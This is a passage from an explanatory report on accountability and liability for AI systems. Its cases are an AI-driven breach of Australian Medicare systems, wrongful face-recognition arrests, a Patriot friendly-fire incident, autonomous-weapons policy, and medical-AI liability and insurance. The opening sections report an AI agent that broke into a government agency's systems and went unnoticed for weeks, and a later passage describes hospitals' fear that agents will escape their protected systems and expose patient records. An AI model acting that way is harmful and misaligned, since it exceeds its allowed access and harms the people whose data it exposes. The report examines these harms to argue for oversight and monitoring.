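OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government for procedures that suited malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind.

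A duty to give notice matters more in this case than in most delegation, because Services Australia had not chosen to use the agent and depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. It had no contract with the developer and no records of what the agent did, whereas a hospital that buys a faulty machine has at least a contract and some records.

In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could heavily penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said nobody should be able to argue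 that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Legislation is planned for 2027.

Penalties for slow reporting would have shortened only part of the delay. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking. OpenAI found this breach by going back through billions of agent runs, and a badly written law could discourage such searches. The regulator should therefore also require companies to monitor their agents as they run. A "failure to prevent" offence might encourage this if the law counts monitoring as a reasonable step.

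Even after the breach, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended that government agencies make greater use of AI in cyber defence while keeping up basic security.

### Robert Williams and the face match

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry image from the store's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition software returned a possible match with an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for thirty hours, although he had been nowhere near the store when the watches were stolen.

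The facial recognition software only gave advice, and several people had a chance to catch its mistake. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, describes how they missed it. Police put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the store, who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate facts that would have cast doubt on both the match and the line-up.

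The line-up added almost no independent evidence to the match. Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search of 20 million licence photos will produce about 20 innocent people, plus the thief if his photo is there. All of them look like the thief, so a witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well pick that person. The police needed evidence that did not depend on Williams's face, such as his location on the day of the theft, and they had more than a year to find it.

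Detroit settled the case in June 2024. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported for the Associated Press, and to change how its police use face recognition. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one. They may not hold a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The city must also train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which police used a face match to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

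The rule on line-ups is probably the most important part. Detroit police had already adopted a weaker rule after arresting Williams. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department said its policy required three independent approvals and allowed officers to use a match only as a tip. Yet in February 2023 Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The victim had picked her photo from a line-up after the face match, so officers formally had more than a tip. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to such line-ups. Metro Times counted at least three people arrested there after false matches, all of them Black.

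### What has happened to the rule since

Other police departments have had similar trouble. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, October 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, over officers' training and their reliance on private security systems. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen known wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is few compared with the number of searches police must have made, but it includes only people who could prove their innocence and whose cases became public.

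A court in Kentucky has applied a rule similar to Detroit's without a settlement. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail for cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case continue. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal lawsuits unless they violate a clearly established right.

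According to Osorio's complaint, Kilmer's department already had a policy that a match was only a lead. If so, the policy failed in Kentucky much as the earlier one had in Detroit. The judge also saw good reason to think no one would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Williams's lawyers raised a similar objection to his warrant.

A magistrate who approves a warrant is a human reviewer, but she can review only what the detective tells her. If every application had to disclose any facial recognition search and list the evidence that does not depend on it, she would have a real chance to refuse. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of facial recognition matches in arrest warrants.

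Some American cities have gone further and banned their police from using face recognition. A ban prevents wrongful arrests of this kind, but it also gives up leads when police have only a clear picture of a violent attacker. Detroit's approach keeps those leads and seems better, as long as a court enforces it.

### Two allied aircraft and one minute to decide

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American crew was operating a Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. They saw a symbol on their radar for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew shot down the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.

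*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the main findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot could also have used a simpler, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes.

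The crew could not easily consult anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base.

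The crew followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real, and nothing on the screen showed whether it was. The American investigation agreed that they had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

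About ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the operators responsible, according to a *Washington Post* article kept by the AI Incident Database.

Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a committee that advises the US defence secretary, explains why even a very low error rate was dangerous. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft during the main fighting, or about one for every 20,000 of the roughly 41,000 missions flown. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, nine of which were enemy missiles, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. As in the hospital and the licence database, real threats were so rare that a few mistakes made up a large share of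 all engagements.

The Defense Science Board found that the system's operation was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But the crew that shot down the Tornado already made the final decision, and almost everything they knew came from the machine. Working communications and the missing codes would probably have protected the Tornado better than additional operator control.

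Better training might have helped too. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that earlier tests had shown the system tended to misclassify targets. Operators' training, which consisted largely of routine drills, did not include these warnings. Hawley described the result as automation bias, but he traced it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before, which punishing the crews would not have corrected.

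### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

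Under this rule, a commander might exercise her judgement by choosing where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may operate, without anyone having to approve each shot. The department left the word "appropriate" flexible because the right amount of control differs between a ship's defence against incoming missiles and a drone that searches for vehicles near a village. The disadvantage is that outsiders can hardly ever show that the department has broken the rule.

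The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it if there is an urgent military need. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado were defending themselves against what looked like a sudden attack, so the exemptions cover circumstances in which mistakes have already killed people.

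In early 2026 the directive was still in force, and OpenAI cited it in its published terms for working with the department. Anthropic wanted a stricter limit and refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered the models too unreliable. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The dispute showed how little the directive forbids. The directive is also only a department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

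### Should governments ban autonomous weapons?

The EURON roadmap did not call for a ban on military robots, but many governments and campaigners now want a treaty. They argue that the laws of war require judgements a machine cannot be trusted to make, such as whether a man with a rifle is surrendering or whether a target is worth the likely civilian deaths. Some also object on principle to letting a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon did. Another, practical worry is that cheap autonomous weapons could let a small group kill on a scale that once required an army.

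The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case against banning autonomous weapons. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, which machines do not feel. A machine also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed. If machines eventually made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

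The Tornado case gives some support to each side. The crew fired to save themselves, and an unmanned battery, with no crew to protect, could have waited until the flight path changed. But the original error came from the computer, and an unmanned battery with the same rules would have fired.

Arkin's argument depends on evidence that does not yet exist. Nobody has run a trial like MASAI for weapons, and doing so would be very hard because armies often do not know whom they have killed, and an enemy will try to deceive the machine in ways that no test anticipated. Until such evidence exists, the case for restraint is stronger for weapons that target people than for those that intercept missiles, where a person usually cannot react in time and a mistaken shot is less likely to hit a civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross drew a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended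 banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The draft text would ban some of these weapons, regulate others, and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the expert group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, but the ordinary laws of war apply to them.

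The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In the UN General Assembly, where governments vote, 156 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons at the committee stage in November 2025, and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as governments did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would probably have stricter rules, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not sign it.

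## Settling who pays before harm occurs: liability law, contracts and insurance

An injured patient needs money for treatment and lost earnings long before the dispute over blame ends. If she has to sue, the outcome depends on whom she can sue, what she can prove and whether the defendant can pay. The developer and the deployer can settle much of this in their contract and insurance before they switch the machine on.

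### Four ways to claim

Suppose software in an emergency department ranks patients by urgency. It gives a woman with chest pain a low priority, and the doctor on duty accepts the ranking. She waits three hours while a heart attack permanently damages her heart. She may have four claims, and her lawyer will probably bring several at once.

| Claim | Against | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The doctor | He took less care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and this caused the damage |
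| Employer's liability for staff | The hospital | Its employee was negligent while doing his job |
| The deployer's own negligence | The hospital | It carelessly chose, tested or monitored the software, or trained its staff badly, and this caused the damage |
| Product liability | The developer | The software was defective, and the defect caused the damage |

A claim against the hospital as employer is usually the most useful to an injured patient, because a hospital has more money than a doctor and must pay for an employee's carelessness even if its managers did nothing wrong. But the claim requires a careless employee, and the law does not treat a program as an employee. If the software sends patients to the queue by itself and no member of staff is careless, the only negligence the hospital can be liable for is its own. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which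 can also defeat the claim unless the hospital presented the doctor as one of its staff.

She may not need to understand the model to prove that the hospital itself was negligent. Its records will show whether it tested the software on its patients and whether anyone investigated when nurses complained about the rankings.

Opaque software causes the most trouble in a claim against the developer. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to struggle to learn how a system works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the system caused a poor outcome. Many American states require plaintiffs to propose an alternative design in at least some cases. An engineer can point to the valve that a failed pump lacked. When a learned model misses a woman's heart attack, an expert might say that the developer should have trained it on more women, but nobody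 knows whether the retrained model would have recognised her heart attack until someone builds it and runs her data through it. Her lawyer might do better to propose a simple written rule as the alternative, such as sending every patient with chest pain to a nurse within ten minutes.

She must also show that a correct ranking would have changed what happened. If every doctor was busy for those three hours, ranking her correctly might not have helped.

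Cohen adds that the defendants may blame one another, and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. Even if she is right, the first patients to sue will pay much of the legal costs of resolving them.

Product liability law mainly covers injury and property damage, so someone who loses only money usually cannot use it. For example, if a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan application, the applicant has to rely on credit, data protection or discrimination law.

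### The new European Product Liability Directive

European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since a 1985 directive, but that directive was written for physical goods, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Its replacement, the Product Liability Directive of October 2024, defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. The only software it excludes is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

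The patient does not have to show that the developer was careless, but she must still prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the software was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the software did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

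Bauer points to another presumption, for cases in which technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient must still show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court can then presume it, and the developer may try to prove the opposite. In the heart attack case, she might show that the software ranked women with chest pain below men with the same symptoms, without having to explain which of its billions of numbers produced the difference.

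The directive also keeps developers liable after release for defects in updates they control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Previously, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. A deployer that substantially modifies a product can become liable as a manufacturer, so a hospital should take legal advice before retraining a model on its own patients' data.

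The presumption about safety requirements will be weaker for some systems than it appears. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet, and until they do, a patient can hardly rely on a breach of them. Patients are still better placed than most claimants, because medical software already has to meet the rules for medical devices.

The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself, and companies cannot claim under it. States may let developers keep a defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer cannot rely on this defence merely by showing that its own staff did not know about the defect.

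The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for governments to write the directive into national law. A hospital that bought its software in 2025 will probably remain under the old rules until an update changes the software enough to count as a new product. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until her state has enacted it, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. France enacted the 1985 directive ten years late, in 1998. A developer that sells across Europe therefore must check each state's law, including whether it allows the defence about scientific knowledge.

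### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have left national negligence law in place but made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant had breached a duty of care, courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output.

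The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Bauer notes that no replacement has been proposed.

Industry groups had argued that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, and would add complexity before anyone knew whether courts needed the new rules. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would leave victims with 27 different national systems and would mainly benefit large technology companies. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, criticised the proposal in a 2025 study for the Parliament because he thought its fault-based rules would remain difficult to use. He preferred strict liability for high-risk systems.

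The two directives overlapped for a patient suing a developer, but the dropped one would also have helped people suing a deployer and people who had suffered discrimination or financial loss. If a learned system rejects a man's job application because of his age, the Product Liability Directive does not help him, and he must now rely on whatever help his national law gives him in proving his case. The withdrawal looks hardest to justify for people like him.

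### American law and the bills before Congress

In the United States, most of these claims fall under state law. Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, said that health care providers remain liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees courts moving towards holding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Both may be right, since Anderson was describing medical care and Hilbert was describing courts in general.

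Developers of medical software have had some strong defences. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause may be fair when doctors can really check the tool's result, but it also lets the developer avoid liability when they can't.

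Federal authorisation can also protect a developer from liability. In 2024 a federal judge in Louisiana ruled that federal law blocked a patient's state-law claims over a Dexcom glucose monitor. The FDA had authorised the monitor through the same route as the eye-screening program IDx-DR, so if other courts agree, a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may struggle to sue its developer. Software the FDA has never examined would not have this protection, which gives developers one reason to seek authorisation.

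Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. In the emergency department case, the hospital and the developer could therefore still try to shift some of the liability to each other.

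Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system with a client, as long as the developers publish information about how the system works and where it fails.

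The RISE Act assumes that a professional who knows a system's limits can prevent the harm. But in the Pakistani trial, even doctors trained to evaluate AI critically scored lower when given faulty recommendations. Published limits are useful, but a doctor can't tell from them which particular recommendation is wrong.

### How a contract can move the bill

Suppose a court awards the woman $1,000,000 and attributes 20% of the fault to the doctor, 40% to the hospital and 40% to the developer. If each pays its own share, the doctor owes $200,000 and the others $400,000 each.

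But the hospital had signed a contract to indemnify the developer, which means covering whatever the developer has to pay because of the software. The hospital now bears $800,000 and the developer nothing, although the court still considers the developer 40% at fault. If the hospital also employs the doctor and pays his share, it bears the whole $1,000,000.

| Arrangement | Doctor | Hospital | Developer | Patient receives |
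|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $200,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies developer | $200,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, and hospital pays for its doctor | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer is bankrupt, each owes only its own share | $200,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Developer is bankrupt, others must cover its share | $333,333 | $666,667 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

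The indemnity does not reduce what the patient receives as long as the hospital can pay. The law on shared fault can matter more to her. In some American states, each defendant owes only its own share, so she loses $400,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Other states and the European directive apply joint and several liability, which lets her collect the full sum from any liable defendant and leaves the defendants to settle the shares among themselves.

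The indemnity does affect safety. Suppose the developer could have prevented this one injury by correcting the fault for $300,000. The correction would have been worth making without the indemnity, because it would have saved the developer $400,000, but with the indemnity it would have saved the developer nothing. The hospital would have paid $300,000 to avoid a bill of $800,000, but it could not change the code and probably did not know about the fault.

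Difficulty of proof has a similar effect. If patients can prove their case only half the time, the developer's expected bill falls from $400,000 to $200,000, and it has no financial reason to spend $300,000 even without an indemnity. In general, a developer saves money by preventing an injury only if

*q* × *s* × *D* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the patient succeeds, *s* the developer's share, *D* the damages and *c* the cost of prevention. An indemnity reduces *s* to zero. The European presumptions raise *q*.

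Bauer applies related reasoning to a developer's promise to pay if its system fails. If a client can prove only half of the failures, the promised payment must be twice the loss to compensate clients fully on average. But courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large. American law generally limits agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss, while English courts since 2015 have allowed a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer thinks that interest could include keeping people able to take over from the machine, though he knows of no court that has accepted this.

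Hospitals sign indemnities because they want the product and may have little bargaining power, or because the developer offers a lower price. Developers can also reasonably argue that they can't control how a hospital uses their software. If a hospital uses a tool designed for adults on children, it should pay for any harm that results. That justifies an indemnity for misuse, but not for the developer's own mistakes.

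KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece about psychiatric software, argues that developers put all the risk of their models' mistakes on the clinician's licence. It says this may have been tolerable for scheduling software but is not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment, and calls for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification" from developers. A hospital could reasonably ask for the same in its contract. The developer would then cover defects in the software, and the hospital would cover use outside the stated limits and failures to install updates.

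Large hospital groups are now arguing over such terms with the leading AI companies. Anderson told Tanner there was a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and who would be responsible for them. The hospitals especially fear that an agent will leave their protected systems and expose patients' records, which would harm thousands of people at once.

### Who should bear the loss?

Proposals for reform range from keeping liability with the professional to paying victims without asking who was at fault.

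| Who pays | Effect on safety | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The professional | Encourages careful checking | She cannot correct the software and may not be able to detect its errors |
| Whoever controlled the risk | Encourages each party to fix what it can | The patient has to find out who controlled what |
| The developer of an autonomous system | Encourages the developer to improve the model for every user | Developers can add a nominal human approval and call the system advisory |
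| The developer or deployer, without proof of fault | Encourages every precaution that costs less than the harm | It may discourage machines that are safer than people |
| A no-fault fund | Weak, unless contributions rise with the harm caused | Careful and careless companies may pay the same |

#### The professional

Leaving liability with the professional has the advantage of simplicity, since the patient knows whom to sue and the doctor is usually insured. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that even on a panel about the AMA's policies, one speaker said doctors who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". He also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

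This works tolerably well for an advisory system if the doctor has time to check both its advice and information from other sources. It works badly if the hospital allows her 30 seconds, because she is then liable for the results of someone else's staffing decision. The AMA also argues in *White House AI Action Plan* that worry about liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI, which could keep useful tools from patients as well as bad ones.

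#### Whoever controlled the risk

The AMA has long wanted liability to fall on those who control the risk. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* describes its earlier policy, which holds that liability should encourage action by whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it, and that anyone who requires the use of a system should bear all the applicable liability. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that the party best placed to act is often the developer or the organisation that bought the software, rather than the doctor.

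The AMA developed this into a fuller framework on 29 October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities and criticises the indemnity clauses in developers' contracts. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA does not think doctors should have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

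In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants it to be liable for harmful errors. One such error would be a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to verify.

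The principle seems sound, but shielding doctors from liability could leave patients with less compensation. If the law simply removes the doctor's liability in the earlier example, the patient may receive $800,000 instead of $1,000,000. To prevent this, the law would have to shift the doctor's $200,000 share to the hospital and the developer, and the AMA's members have less reason than patients to care about that change.

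The words "as intended" are also a problem. If the developer's instructions tell doctors to verify every recommendation, a doctor who accepts a wrong one has arguably not used the product as intended. He would then lose the shield when automation bias makes him most likely to need it. The licence in the Alabama case suggests that developers would write such instructions. A workable shield should therefore depend on what a doctor could realistically check in the time he had.

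Hospitals and device makers each want someone else to do the monitoring and bear the liability that comes with it. Hospitals often cannot examine how the systems they use work, so they want developers to monitor the systems' performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

#### The developer of an autonomous system

The case for making the developer pay is much stronger when the machine decides alone. Under the AMA's earlier policy, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, called the policy reassuring because it holds developers accountable for rigorous validation. A company with good trial results has a commercial reason to support such a policy, since liability would cost competitors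 with weaker evidence more.

The difficulty is deciding which systems are autonomous. A developer could ask a doctor to press a button to approve each decision, then call the product advisory. Cigna's doctors gave similar approval when they signed off rejections in batches. Courts would have to ignore the label and ask whether the doctor had the time and information to reach a different decision.

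#### Strict liability and no-fault funds

Strict liability avoids that argument, because the patient need not show that anyone was careless. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not adopt the proposal.

The best objection to strict liability for machines is that it treats them more harshly than people. Suppose a hospital's doctors harm 5 patients in every 1,000 and a machine would harm 4. Doctors are liable only for negligence, so perhaps one of their 5 patients would receive compensation, while all 4 of the machine's patients would receive it under strict liability. The hospital would then pay four times as much in compensation for using the safer option, and might keep the doctors instead. One answer is to compensate every patient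 injured by treatment, whether a doctor or a machine chose it.

Since the 1970s, New Zealand has had a public scheme that pays for injuries caused by treatment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensation. The American vaccine injury programme is narrower and is funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Such funds pay without a long argument about fault, but a flat tax gives a careless manufacturer no reason to improve. A fund for AI could charge developers more if their systems injured more people, although it would still have to establish which injuries the systems had caused. If a system missed a heart attack, for example, the fund would have to work out how much damage earlier treatment would have prevented.

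Britain's approach to self-driving cars may be the most useful model. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for hospitals would let the woman with the heart attack claim from the hospital's insurer without investigating the software. The insurer, which has more money and expertise than a patient, would then pursue the developer. Because it would see claims from many hospitals, it might also recognise a fault that looks like an isolated accident in each. Victims would be paid quickly, and the party that controlled the risk would still be liable, provided that an indemnity clause could not cancel the insurer's right to recover.

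### Insurance for decisions that no person made

A doctor's malpractice policy normally covers claims arising from the professional services of the people it names, so it may not cover a chatbot that renews a prescription by itself. Utah therefore required companies in its sandbox to insure against medical harm or set aside their own money to cover it. Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner this might be a sign that more technology companies will accept a share of the liability.

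Insurers find such risks hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from, and because one fault can injure patients in many places. Suppose an insurer covers 500 hospitals, each with a 1% chance this year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $5 million on average and almost never more than $12 million. If all 500 use the same software and a single fault would affect every one, the average is still $5 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $500 million bill. The insurer needs far more capital to prepare for that loss, so it will charge more, limit its coverage or refuse to insure the risk.

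Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy terms for American insurers, made available optional standard wording that excludes injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Specialist cover is also available. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some Lloyd's insurers began covering losses from underperforming AI in 2025.

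An insurance exclusion for generative AI would probably apply to a chatbot like Doctronic's but not to a program like Transpara, which scores mammograms and generates no text or images. A hospital's general liability policy usually excludes professional services, so its malpractice policy matters more. The hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether the malpractice policy covers a decision that no clinician reviewed.

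Indemnities can create another gap, because many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder took on only by contract. In the earlier example, the hospital's insurer might pay the hospital's own $400,000 but refuse to pay the developer's $400,000. The hospital would then have to pay that second amount itself, so it has good reason to show the contract to its insurer before signing.

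Requiring developers to insure, as the AMA proposes, would help only if the coverage were large enough. If one faulty update injures 40 patients and each is owed $1 million, a policy with an annual limit of $10 million pays a quarter of the total. A legislature could tie the minimum coverage to the number of patients a system serves, so that it rises as the developer expands.

Insurers might also make the systems safer by charging less for a machine with good trial results or refusing to cover one whose errors nobody measures. This depends on whether they examine what they insure. Bauer argues that clients cannot judge quality from insurance cover, however large the sum, if the insurer does not monitor the developer. He also warns that a long withdrawal of cover could do lasting damage in countries such as England. Developers could no longer afford large promises, so courts would have less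 reason to recognise the interest behind them, and might still not recognise it when insurers returned. This prediction comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, and no one has yet observed the effect.

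## Judging the professional who followed or overrode the machine

The emergency doctor who accepted the software's low priority rating for a woman with a heart attack could face a negligence claim, and so could a doctor who ignored a correct warning. In either case, the court would ask what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, but it is still unclear how much the machine's advice should count.

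### Eight possible cases

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through the possible cases under American law. In their example, software recommends either the standard dose or an unusual dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or override it. In the table, the unusual dose is a high one, and the wrong dose injures her.

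| The machine recommends | The machine is | The doctor | The patient gets | Result | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Standard dose | Good | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Overrides | High dose | Injury | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Standard dose | Injury | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Overrides | High dose | Good | No |
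| High dose | Right | Follows | High dose | Good | No |
| High dose | Right | Overrides | Standard dose | Injury | No, but this may change |
| High dose | Wrong | Follows | High dose | Injury | Yes, but this may change |
| High dose | Wrong | Overrides | Standard dose | Good | No |

Of the eight cases, the doctor is likely to be liable only in the two where the high dose injured the patient, whatever the machine advised. Without an injury there is normally no claim, and a doctor who gave standard care has usually met her duty even if the treatment failed. The doctor's safest course is therefore to use the machine to confirm standard care and otherwise ignore it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues regretted this because doctors might reject recommendations that are better than standard care.

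### When using the machine becomes standard care

Two of the answers could change if competent doctors routinely followed such software. A doctor who gave the high dose on the machine's advice could defend herself by showing that her colleagues would have done the same, and a doctor who rejected correct advice to give the high dose might become liable. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected the defence to become available well before the new liability. That seems likely, because American courts generally protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, even if its methods are becoming old-fashioned.

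Even if doctors had a duty to consult the machine, they would not have to obey it. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave MDedge the example of software that detects blood clots in the lungs. If using it became standard care, a doctor who missed a clot without using it could be at legal risk. But a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy is negligent even if the machine recommended it.

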